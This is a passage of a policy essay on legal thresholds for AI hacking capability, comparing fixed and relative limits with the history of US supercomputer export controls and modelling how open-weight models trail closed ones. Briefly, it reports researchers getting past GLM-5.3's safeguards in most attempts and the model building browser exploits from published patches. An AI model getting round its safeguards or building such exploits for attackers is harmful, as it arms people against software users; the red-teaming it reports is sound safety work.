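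A company that writes its own threshold has fair notice of it, but two equally capable models can face different duties. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk for everyone, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but it leaves each company to decide which test results indicate such a risk. A company can also make commitments that are easy to meet. The EU code is stricter about evidence, since it expects evaluations to be reproducible and often asks for outside evaluators, but it doesn't prescribe a single pass mark.

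The American order's threshold, by contrast, could in principle treat every closed model alike, and a company can't weaken it by rewriting a policy. A statute could combine the two approaches by pairing a common public threshold with private tasks. In July, researchers proposed a shared pass mark on The Last Ones that already specifies most of the public threshold.

### A test between rival states

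Secrecy is a bigger obstacle between governments. If the NSA announced that a Chinese model had crossed an agreed red line on a classified test, China would have no reason to believe it, and the US would be just as suspicious of a secret Chinese test. The joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 don't solve this problem, because the two governments are allies. A rival could reasonably suspect that the government that owns a cyber range had shown its own companies how to complete it.

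An agreement would therefore need a test that neither side controls. Each state could write half of the tasks and, before seeing the other's models, hand over a digital fingerprint of its half, a short string that changes if anyone alters the files. After the test, each side would reveal its tasks so the other could check them against the fingerprint.

The fingerprint would prevent late changes to the tasks but not biased tasks. A state that knew its own tasks could train its models to fail them, so each state's models should face only the other side's tasks. But then each side would want to write easy tasks, to push the rival's models over the limit. Using a frozen open-weight model that both sides can run as a reference would help correct for this. Suppose the reference model solves 30 of the 50 American tasks and 20 of the 50 Chinese ones, and the agreement sets the limit at 15 more tasks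 than the reference model solves. Chinese models would reach the limit at 45 of the American tasks, and American models at 35 of the Chinese ones. Writing easier tasks would gain a state little, because the reference model would also solve more of them. A state could still look for tasks that suit the rival's models unusually well, so both sides would need the right to reject some tasks afterwards.

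Neither state would want to send its best model's parameters to the other. Inspectors from both could instead watch the test on isolated computers at a neutral site, then compare a fingerprint of the tested parameters with one from the copy in use. The tasks should contain artificial flaws, because a test built on real zero-days would give each side new weapons. Artificial flaws are a less realistic test of whether a model can find unknown ones, but the two states might have to accept that in return for a safer test.

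Both sides would also have to agree on when to retest, who settles disputes and how to replace the tasks once they are public. The test would cover only the models each state declared. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as records of computing use at large data centres, to find undeclared ones.

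## Export limits on computers: a fixed technical bar that had to be raised

The United States has already regulated one fast-moving technology with an absolute threshold. From the 1990s, companies needed a licence to export computers above a published speed to countries such as China and Russia, because fast computers help with designing weapons, breaking codes and running military operations. Officials could still approve these sales, so the threshold was not a red line. In 2001 they approved 15 of the 16 applications for the fastest machines.

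Export limits were set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which manufacturers calculated from a computer's design. The limit rose from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 190,000 by January 2002, doubling about once a year on average.

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, traces these changes. From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers by risk. The table gives the limit for civilian buyers in the third tier, which included China, India and Russia. Military buyers in that tier faced a lower limit until August 2000.

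| Date | Limit | Ordinary machines at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | About 6 for an Intel 386, a common PC chip |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | – |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | 408 for a PC with a 350 MHz Pentium II (1998) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | – |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | – |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 3,000 to 4,000 for the fastest mass-market chip |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 6,100 for a chip expected in late 2000 |
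| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 6,000 to 12,000 for most new desktop PCs (2004) |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new unit) | 0.0384 for a chip expected by the end of 2007 |

The limit rose steeply but stayed at roughly the same multiple of an ordinary PC's speed. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress, gives a figure of 408 MTOPS for a 1998 PC. The limit of 7,000 was about 17 times as high. In 2004 the limit was 16 to 32 times the speed of most new desktops. The nominally fixed limit therefore followed the market over the years, much as a relative threshold with a rolling baseline would.

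Officials left one much lower limit unchanged. In 1998 a computer of 6 MTOPS or more still needed a licence for export to Sudan or Syria, although an ordinary PC was 68 times as fast. When the government changed units in 2006, it converted the old limit without raising it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). Practically every PC exceeded the limit, so it no longer distinguished powerful computers from ordinary ones.

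### Why the number kept moving

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) attributes one round of increases to "continuing technological advancement in the computer industry". Officials often set the limit just above the speed of the next machine that companies expected to sell in large numbers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) explains that officials chose 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000 because they expected an eight-processor computer of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year. They chose 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002 because the industry expected many servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips, and those servers would run at about that speed.

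Governments can keep track of a few hundred supercomputers, but not of tens of thousands of machines a month sold through resellers. A 1995 Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments suggested that tracking becomes difficult somewhere between 200 units and several thousand. According to the study, computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable, and it predicted that those of 7,000 would be by 1997. The government then set the civilian limit at 7,000 and the military limit at 2,000. Officials could not explain to GAO why they had chosen a military limit that the study had described as unenforceable.

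Buyers could also get around the limit by linking small computers into a cluster. By May 1999, clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the government set the following year. A research centre in India, one of the third-tier countries, had built a cluster.

Clusters were an imperfect substitute. Experts at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because staff had to do by hand much of the work that a manufacturer's software normally does. A Defense Department study in October 2001 found that clusters did not match the overall performance of American stand-alone machines. The State Department replied that clusters were good enough for the vast majority of uses. If both were right, the limit could no longer deny a country the computing power, but it could still slow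 the country down by forcing it to use clumsier equipment.

The evidence that foreign companies sold equivalent machines was weaker. In 1998, GAO found that subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad. Of the three Japanese competitors, two reported no sales to third-tier countries, and the third gave no usable figures. China and India had built their own computers, but American officials believed these ran at only about 2,000 to 2,500 MTOPS.

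### Changing the measure

By 2000, government experts and computer companies agreed that MTOPS was out of date. The figure depended heavily on clock speed and ignored how fast the computer could fetch data from memory. A computer's actual performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. The formula also counted simple operations that cheap chips had become very good at, mainly to handle multimedia. An ordinary system could therefore get the same rating as a vector supercomputer, which applies one instruction to many numbers at once and was more useful for military work.

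The replacement, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only high-precision arithmetic and gives vector processors more weight:

**APP = 0.9 × V + 0.3 × N**

where V is the peak speed of the vector processors and N is that of all the others, both in trillions of operations per second. With the limit at 0.75, a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion operations per second, but a cluster of ordinary chips needed one only above 2.5 trillion. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose this level partly because Chinese clusters were already among the 500 fastest computers in the world.

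The new measure was more accurate, but it also relaxed the control. Since 2002 the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for export with extensive conditions. Under the new limit, 28 of them needed no licence, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006). A later rule, quoted in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, raised the new APP limit as well, after an international agreement in December 2009.

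### Foreign availability

Congress had tied export controls to the market long before these increases. *Public Law 96-72* (1979), the Export Administration Act, requires the Secretary of Commerce to review whether controlled countries can get the same goods from outside the United States, a test called foreign availability. If the goods are available "in sufficient quantity and of sufficient quality" to make the licence requirement ineffective, the Secretary must drop the requirement.

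Let K be the limit and F(t) the speed of the fastest computer that a controlled country can readily buy elsewhere at time t. The law then requires, in effect,

**K ≥ F(t)**

An exporter sees only the export limit, K, which is a fixed number. But F, the baseline of performance available from foreign suppliers, changes over time, and whenever it rises above K, the government has to raise K or justify keeping it. For example, if a foreign company begins selling a 10,000-MTOPS machine to China in quantity, a limit of 7,000 MTOPS is hard to defend, even if a 7,000-MTOPS machine is as useful for designing weapons as it was the year before.

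The test has some protections against raising the limit too easily. A finding of foreign availability requires reliable evidence, not just an exporter's unsupported claim. Even after such a finding, the President can keep a control if dropping it would harm national security, but the Secretary must then publish the reasons and the estimated economic cost. The President must also open negotiations with the supplying countries to end the availability, so the law allows for lowering F as well as raising K. The United States and Japan, then the two main makers of supercomputers, had such an arrangement from 1984. It was strained in 1993, when the United States loosened its limits without Japan's agreement.

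A separate clause on "indexing" allowed performance limits to rise each year so that controls on obsolete goods would lapse. In 2000, GAO collected proposals that went further. Under one, from Sandia National Laboratory, officials would check every six months which American chips had entered mass production and set the limit at a multiple of one chip's speed. With a multiple of 8, a chip of 4,000 MTOPS would give a limit of 32,000, and a new chip of 6,100 would raise it to 48,800. Another proposal would have required licences for any machine fast enough to join the list of the world's 500 fastest. Both would have made the rolling baseline explicit, and officials would not have had to decide on each increase. But one official objected that an index based on sales would have nothing to do with national security.

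In 1998 the Commerce Department told GAO that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War concept, and that what mattered was worldwide availability, which includes American products. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency pointed out that the United States helped create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts. Under Commerce's broader test, American sales could therefore become the reason for raising the limit again.

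### The auditors' criticism

A 1997 law required the President to justify to Congress each increase in the limit for third-tier countries. Each report had to cover foreign availability, every militarily significant use of the newly freed computers, and the effect of those uses on national security. GAO repeatedly found that the reports dealt mainly with availability and neglected the other two. The August 2000 report covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses of computers up to the new limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that the next increase, to 85,000 MTOPS, was also inadequately justified.

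The case for raising the limit to 190,000 was weak even on availability, because most of the machines the higher limit was meant to keep up with were not yet on sale. The President's report named ten companies expected to be selling the 32-processor servers by early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one, the American company Unisys, was making such a machine by May. Some of the others had no plans to make one. The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign availability, because the industry had made its case informally.

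Defense officials told GAO that the government had set the new limit according to the market and what it thought it could control, rather than the computers' military uses. Yet computers at or below that limit met 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs. The Energy Department had concluded in 2001 that an effective speed of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers, and the new limit was 19 times that speed.

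The Commerce Department replied that it had reviewed the matter thoroughly, and quoted GAO's own finding from 2000 that clusters had made the controls ineffective. GAO answered that clusters were slower and less convenient to use, and that the higher limit spared users those drawbacks. The State Department admitted gaps in the analysis but said they did not change the conclusion, because nobody could effectively control such computers any more. It argued that weapons designers could do most of their work on uncontrolled machines, only slightly more slowly.

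In 2006 the Defense Department told GAO that a full analysis was impractical because military uses were so varied and computers changed so fast. It added that many of the exported machines were becoming obsolete. GAO replied that a computer that is obsolete for the American government may still be useful to another country's military. GAO had been asking for a proper threat assessment since 1998. The Defense Department said only that it had "considered" national security, and GAO eventually recorded the recommendation as not implemented.

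The State Department's argument is a good reason to raise a limit that no longer works, but it doesn't make the security analysis unnecessary. A government that can't stop a capability from spreading still needs the analysis to know what to defend against and to decide whether delaying the spread is worth the lost sales. In 2002 a delay was probably still possible, because few companies made the new servers, and the sales at stake were small.

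### How far the comparison with hacking goes

Two engineers who apply the MTOPS formula to the same design should get the same answer, even before anyone has built the computer. Nobody can calculate a model's hacking ability from its design. Evaluators have to test for it, and the results vary with the test set-up. A legal limit on hacking ability would therefore be harder to apply than the limit on computers, even if governments never had to raise it.

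Export officials faced milder versions of these problems. A company could ship a computer with one processor and three empty slots, which the buyer could fill later. One proposal was to rate each machine as if every slot were filled. The equivalent for AI would be to test a model with the best available harness and a large token budget. But nobody can list the harnesses that attackers will build next year the way an inspector can count empty slots.

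The government's technical advisers also considered replacing the calculation with a standard speed test called Linpack. They noted that the result would depend on the operating system, which the exporter might not know. Some industry representatives said that designers could find ways around any test the government chose. Both objections are stronger for cyber ranges and CTFs.

Supercomputers are also easier to track than open-weight models. A supercomputer is a large object that an inspector can visit, although about 700 required inspections in China were still outstanding in January 2002. An open-weight model can reach thousands of users within hours, which leaves officials no time to track the first few hundred copies.

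A fast computer is also a less direct means of harm than a hacking model. To simulate a nuclear explosion, a country needs secret test data and trained scientists as well as a supercomputer. A model that can break into a network by itself supplies much of the necessary expertise along with the tool. Raising a limit on hacking because the ability has spread would therefore probably help attackers more than raising the limit on computers did.

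## How fixed and relative thresholds behave as capabilities spread

The export limit on computers was written as an absolute threshold, but officials kept raising it as ordinary machines improved. Limits on AI hacking face the same pressure. A simple model of growth helps predict which thresholds would move, how fast, and when a threshold left unchanged would stop working.

Suppose the best model's score doubles every T months, and the best freely available model reaches each score L months later. If the leader scores C today, then in t months the scores will be

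**Leader = C × 2^(t/T)**

**Free = C × 2^((t − L)/T)**

Dividing the leader's score by the free model's gives a ratio of

**2^(L/T)**

The ratio doesn't depend on t, so the leader stays ahead by the same multiple however capable both models become, as long as the lag and the doubling time don't change. A model's time horizon in expert hours is the most suitable score because it has no maximum, whereas the number of steps completed on a cyber range can't keep doubling.

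With the doubling time of 4.7 months that AISI estimated in February 2026, a four-month lag gives a ratio of 1.8 and an eight-month lag gives about 3.3. A rule that restricts any model at least twice as capable as the best free one would therefore cover the leader if the lag were eight months, but not if it were four. In general, a rule that requires a multiple m over the free baseline fires when

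**L ≥ T × log₂(m)**

For a twofold rule this is L ≥ T, so a model has to be at least 4.7 months ahead. A threefold rule requires a lead of about 7.4 months.

A relative rule of this kind sets no fixed limit on capability. Since the free baseline doubles every 4.7 months, the capability the rule allows also doubles, growing almost sixfold a year. If the rule allows models that can handle nine-hour tasks today, it will allow models that can handle 53-hour tasks in a year and 310-hour tasks in two.

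The results depend on the doubling time. Lyptus Research's estimate of 5.7 months covers only the period since 2024, and The Decoder reports Lyptus's estimate for the period since 2019 as 9.8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded AISI's trend, so the table also includes a hypothetical doubling time of three months.

| Doubling time | Ratio with a 4-month lag | Ratio with an 8-month lag | Growth per year |
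|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8-fold |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus) | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.3-fold |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 1.8 | 3.3 | 5.9-fold |
| 3 months (invented) | 2.5 | 6.3 | 16-fold |

If free models stay the same number of months behind, faster progress makes a twofold rule stricter, because each month of lead then means a larger gap in capability. The rule restricts fewer models as free models catch up, even though the free tools available to attackers are improving.

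A margin in fixed units behaves differently from a multiple. If the leader can handle eight-hour tasks and free models trail by four months, the gap is 3.6 hours. A year later, with the same four-month lag, the gap is 21 hours, so a rule with d set at 10 hours would fire in the second year but not the first. On a cyber range, the gap eventually shrinks instead, as both models approach the maximum score.

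### How each threshold moves

The table applies the model to the thresholds that companies and governments have used or proposed. It assumes that T is 4.7 months and the lag is constant.

| Threshold | Compared with | Growth in tolerated capability per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical level | Nothing | None, unless OpenAI rewrites it |
| The proposed pass mark on The Last Ones | Nothing | None |
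| Google's cyber threshold | A world without generative AI | Only as much as ordinary tools improve |
| Reflection's rating of Beam | Comparable open-weight models | About 5.9-fold |
| The US framework, if it covers only "state of the art" models | The best models of the day | About 5.9-fold |
| A human team with fixed tools | That team | None |
| A human team with the latest AI | That team | As much as the AI improves the team's results |
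| US export limit on computers, 1992 to 2002 | Nothing, on paper | About twofold, by official decision |

A relative rule becomes a fixed one if its baseline is frozen. Suppose the best free model can handle 4.4-hour tasks when a regulator freezes the baseline. A twofold rule then permanently sets the limit at 8.9 hours. In the example, the leader crosses that limit within a month, and the free models cross it about four months later.

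If AI does most of a human team's work, the age of the tools the team is allowed to use plays the same role as L. A baseline team limited to year-old models would be about 12 months behind the leader, and the leader would be almost six times as capable.

### How far free models trail

AISI tested two open-weight models in mid-2026 and put their lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the cyber ranges, which AISI considers weaker evidence because there are fewer of them, it only matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also put the model's hacking ability level with Opus 4.6, but put its overall ability level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, so its lag was smaller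 in hacking than overall.

The lag estimates differ enough to change whether a model is restricted. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a four-month lag gives a ratio of 1.8 and a seven-month lag gives 2.8. Under a twofold rule, the leading closed model would be unrestricted if the regulator relied on AISI's short tasks, but restricted if it relied on the cyber ranges.

The joint UK AISI / CAISI assessment of Kimi K3 in July reported scores rather than a lag, and these also give mixed evidence. Kimi K3's average on The Last Ones was close to Opus 4.6's with the same budget, which suggests a lag of about five months. But on ExploitBench it was far behind the best closed models because it never achieved arbitrary code execution. It ranked above GLM-5.2 on both tests.

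Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed the gap again. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, found that the model could build complete exploits by itself. Five months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to do so. But GLM-5.3 is still well short of the current leaders. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), it completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the laboratory's best result for an open model.

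Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index from the research group Epoch AI and found that GLM-5.3 scored where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier. With T at 4.7 months, the ratio is 2.4 to 2.8, enough to cross a twofold threshold. With Lyptus's 5.7 months, it is 2.1 to 2.3, which is barely enough.

The lag between open-weight and closed models shrinks when a developer releases a strong open-weight model and then grows until the next release, so Epoch's figure being larger than AISI's lower estimate doesn't necessarily mean that open-weight models are falling behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* in late October that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months before. Those models would date from March or April, so GLM-5.3 would have been only four to five months behind when its weights came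 out in August. A twofold rule could therefore leave the leader unrestricted in August and restrict it in October. A regulator would have to fix the date of the comparison or average the lag over a year.

Comparing scores also leaves out price. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. For the same money, an attacker could attempt about 45 times as many of these tasks with DeepSeek. The second model to reach a given level can therefore add danger even if its uplift under a relative threshold is zero.

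Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own guarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the result is plausible because AISI also met almost no resistance when it tested earlier open-weight models. A free baseline should therefore reflect the most an attacker can get out of the free model, rather than how the model responds to ordinary requests.

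### Small steps that add up

Suppose a law forbids the release of any model more than twice as capable as the best open-weight model. Three developers in turn release open-weight models, each 1.5 times as capable as the best one before it. All three releases are legal, but the last model is about 3.4 times as capable as the best open-weight model at the start (1.5³ ≈ 3.4). The law would have forbidden that same model if a developer had released it first.

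At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a 1.5-fold improvement takes about 2.7 months, so the three steps would take about eight months. At that rate, a company that compares each model only with its own predecessor could stay under a twofold threshold indefinitely by releasing a model every four months.

Something like this may have happened in the summer of 2026. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a third more than GLM-5.2's 24%. GLM-5.3 followed in August. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop exploits was more than twice that of its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). If both comparisons used the same scale, and GLM-5.3's gain was only slightly more than twofold, it would be about 1.5 times as capable as Kimi K3. Neither release would have crossed a twofold threshold, yet the ability of the best free model would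 have more than doubled in under three months. The comparisons may well use different scales, so this is only suggestive.

Whether a model counts as "twice as capable" also depends on the scale used. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3's score was 1.3 times GLM-5.2's, but its odds of success were 1.5 times as high. Using odds is closer to how CAISI combines results from several tests. A developer that could choose the scale could make its model's improvement look smaller.

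One fix is to add a cumulative limit, such as a ban on any model more than three times as capable as the best free model on 1 January. The third release in the example would then fail, though its developer could fairly object that it had added no more than the other two. A law meant to limit the total danger has to block some release, or it will let every small step through.

### When many models pass a fixed threshold

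A fixed threshold doesn't have this problem, because small steps eventually reach it. Its weakness is that restricting the leaders keeps the capability away from most attackers only for a time. In the growth model, free models reach the threshold L months after the leader, and from then on anyone can download the capability.

For The Last Ones, this took about three months, if Kimi K3's single success counts. The version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI released in early September solved the harder Zero Energy range. A lag of four to seven months would put the first open-weight solution between January and April 2027. It could come later, because AISI cautions that its measured lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps.

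Limiting one company may achieve little. In June 2026, export controls made Anthropic withdraw its newest models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that the withdrawal was worldwide because Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Less than three months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which was weaker than the newest closed models but had the kind of ability that had caused the concern.

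Once free models have passed a fixed threshold, a government can abandon the threshold, raise it, or enforce it against everyone. Abandoning it whenever a free equivalent appears amounts to a relative rule. The US raised its threshold for computers. OpenAI's marginal-risk provision allows a milder version of this, which lets the company keep the threshold but weaken the required safeguards.

Enforcing the rule against everyone is the hardest option, because it then has to bind companies in rival states. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports a small sign that this isn't hopeless: Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Vetted security partners evaluated the model during the delay, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But Z.ai acted voluntarily, and it then published the weights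 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. The delay was also short compared with the pace of progress, since at a doubling time of 4.7 months the leader improves by only about 7% in two weeks.

Supporters of a prohibition can reply that its purpose may be to prevent capabilities from spreading in the first place. The argument that restraining one model changes little depends on other developers releasing theirs anyway. If every developer has to stop below the threshold, the free baseline never reaches it. T and L, which appear as constants in the growth model, depend on what companies train and publish. If only the leaders stop at a given level, free models will still reach that level L months later. Governments therefore have a few months to make the prohibition binding on open-weight developers.

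The security researcher Joshua Saxe gives another reason to focus on the spread of capabilities. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argues that an open model behind the frontier is more dangerous than the leading model, because criminals can run it privately and use it at many stages of an attack, with teams of semi-autonomous agents working through victims' networks. A relative rule that uses freely available models as its baseline is nearly useless against this danger, because the open model is the baseline.

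This reply works only for capabilities that nobody has released yet, because no government can recall copies that are already available. A prohibition therefore has to start above the level of today's best free model, and if negotiators take a year to agree on a level, free models may have already passed it.

### Better defences

The danger from a given capability also depends on how well its targets are defended. If defenders improve faster than the model does, the model's score can rise while the danger falls.

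*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on the "patch gap", the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. Mozilla publishes security fixes in the Firefox browser's code before it ships them to users. GLM-5.3 used these fixes to identify the flaws, then built a webpage that could read a file on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 in computing per version.

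The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October. After the fix, those attacks no longer worked without changes, although GLM-5.3 and its benchmark scores were the same as before. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed despite about $100,000 of computing. The researchers don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger model might succeed.

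Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours for each attack, and its fastest attempt took 12. If a fix becomes public a week before users get it, an attacker who needs 48 hours to build an attack has five days left to use it. If the gap were one day, that attacker would be too late, but an attacker who needs only 12 hours would still have 12 left. Vendors could therefore reduce the danger considerably by shortening the gap, without changing the model.

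Defenders can also prepare during the lag. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a window in which people with access to the best closed systems can act before attackers get similar ones. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview through its Glasswing programme, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. L therefore measures how much time defenders have as well as how far free models trail. A relative rule that stops restricting the leaders when the lag is short would lift the restriction when defenders have the least time to prepare.

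Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it and users install the fix. In October 2026 Microsoft patched more than 1,400 flaws. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) describes this as a benefit of the "forced correction" for mature vendors and their customers. *AISN #84* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the same month brought so many serious flaws and incidents that some experts called it "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) notes reports that emergency responders were under strain, but takes this as a sign that the system is working. The optimism and the alarm could both be justified, because a rush to fix old flaws can make software safer in the long run and still leave users exposed for months.

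Researchers disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more overall. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, then considers how AI would affect each. For example, defenders control the design of their networks and can monitor them, while attackers choose their target and need to succeed only once. Lohn concludes that AI will strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, so there is no single answer for the whole field.

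The effect probably differs between organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. A company that updates quickly may be getting safer, while a hospital with old equipment still has the same flaws and faces more capable attackers.

Suppose an expert needs 20 hours to break into a typical company's network, and better defences raise this to 60. A model that can handle 40-hour tasks could probably complete the attack before the improvement but not after it. A fixed threshold of 40 hours would treat the model the same in both cases. This is a reason to review the threshold as defences improve, but not a reason to expect that they will make it unnecessary. To keep pace with time horizons that double every 4.7 months, the company would have to make its network almost six times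 as hard to break into every year.

A threshold defined against current targets becomes harder to cross as defences improve. OpenAI's Critical level partly works this way because it refers to "hardened" systems, and what counts as hardened changes as vendors improve their products. But testers have to choose the target, and a model that fails against the latest browser may still be able to break into thousands of organisations that don't run it.

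### Combining the two kinds of threshold

One way to combine fixed and relative thresholds is to set a fixed floor and review it on dates chosen in advance. The floor stays in force until a review changes it. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the leading model becomes 2.4 times as capable between half-yearly reviews and almost six times as capable between yearly ones, so reviewing the floor less than twice a year seems too infrequent to be useful.

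Reviewers would need to determine whether attackers can already get the capability elsewhere and whether the remaining danger is acceptable. Officials who raised the export limits on computers focused mostly on availability. A rule could keep reviewers from doing the same by leaving the old threshold in place unless they publish evidence on both questions. They might, for instance, raise the threshold after showing that vendors had fixed the flaws that made the capability dangerous. If they could show only that a free model had reached the threshold, it would stay, even if it had become difficult to enforce.

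A frozen baseline is simpler, and an open-weight model is a convenient choice for it. The tester should first train the model to be as dangerous as an attacker could make it. OpenAI did something similar with its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how researchers trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges to maximize its hacking ability, then compared it with other open and closed models. Even after this training, it did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3.

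If a regulator updates the frozen baseline every January to that year's best free model, the threshold rises almost sixfold at each switch. Over the long term, this threshold would be no stricter than one with a rolling baseline, because both grow at the same rate. It would rise in larger, more predictable steps, though, so companies would know where they stood during the year.

A third design uses a fixed threshold for prohibition and a relative one for safeguards. Suppose the leading model can handle eight-hour tasks and the best free model can handle 4.4-hour tasks. The law requires strong safeguards for any model at least 1.5 times as capable as the best free one, and bans any model that can handle 100-hour tasks. The leading model needs safeguards now because it is 1.8 times as capable as the best free one. In about 17 months it would reach 100 hours and be banned, although the ratio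 would still be 1.8. The best free model would reach 100 hours four months later and also be banned.

This division fits the purpose of each measure. Strict safeguards on one model do little good if attackers can download an equally useful one without them, so it makes sense for safeguard decisions to consider what other models can do. A ban that aims to keep a capability from spreading should still apply after somebody breaks it. Companies now tend to do the reverse. Google, for example, considers rivals' models only after a frozen baseline has triggered a full review. Such schemes set no capability level above which rivals' behaviour stops counting.

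The relative part still lets capabilities accumulate without strong safeguards. In the example, a model that can handle six-hour tasks doesn't need them today. A year later, when free models can handle 26-hour tasks, a model that can handle 38-hour tasks wouldn't need them either. A lower fixed threshold for basic safeguards would fix this. Every model that can handle tasks longer than, say, 10 hours would need monitoring and vetting of users, whatever other models were available. The relative rule could add to these requirements but not remove them. However, like the proposed pass mark on The Last Ones, even this lower threshold could amount to a ban for developers who publish their weights. Lawmakers would have to decide whether they wanted that result. If they exempted open-weight models, the free baseline would keep rising, and the safeguards on closed models would protect less and less.
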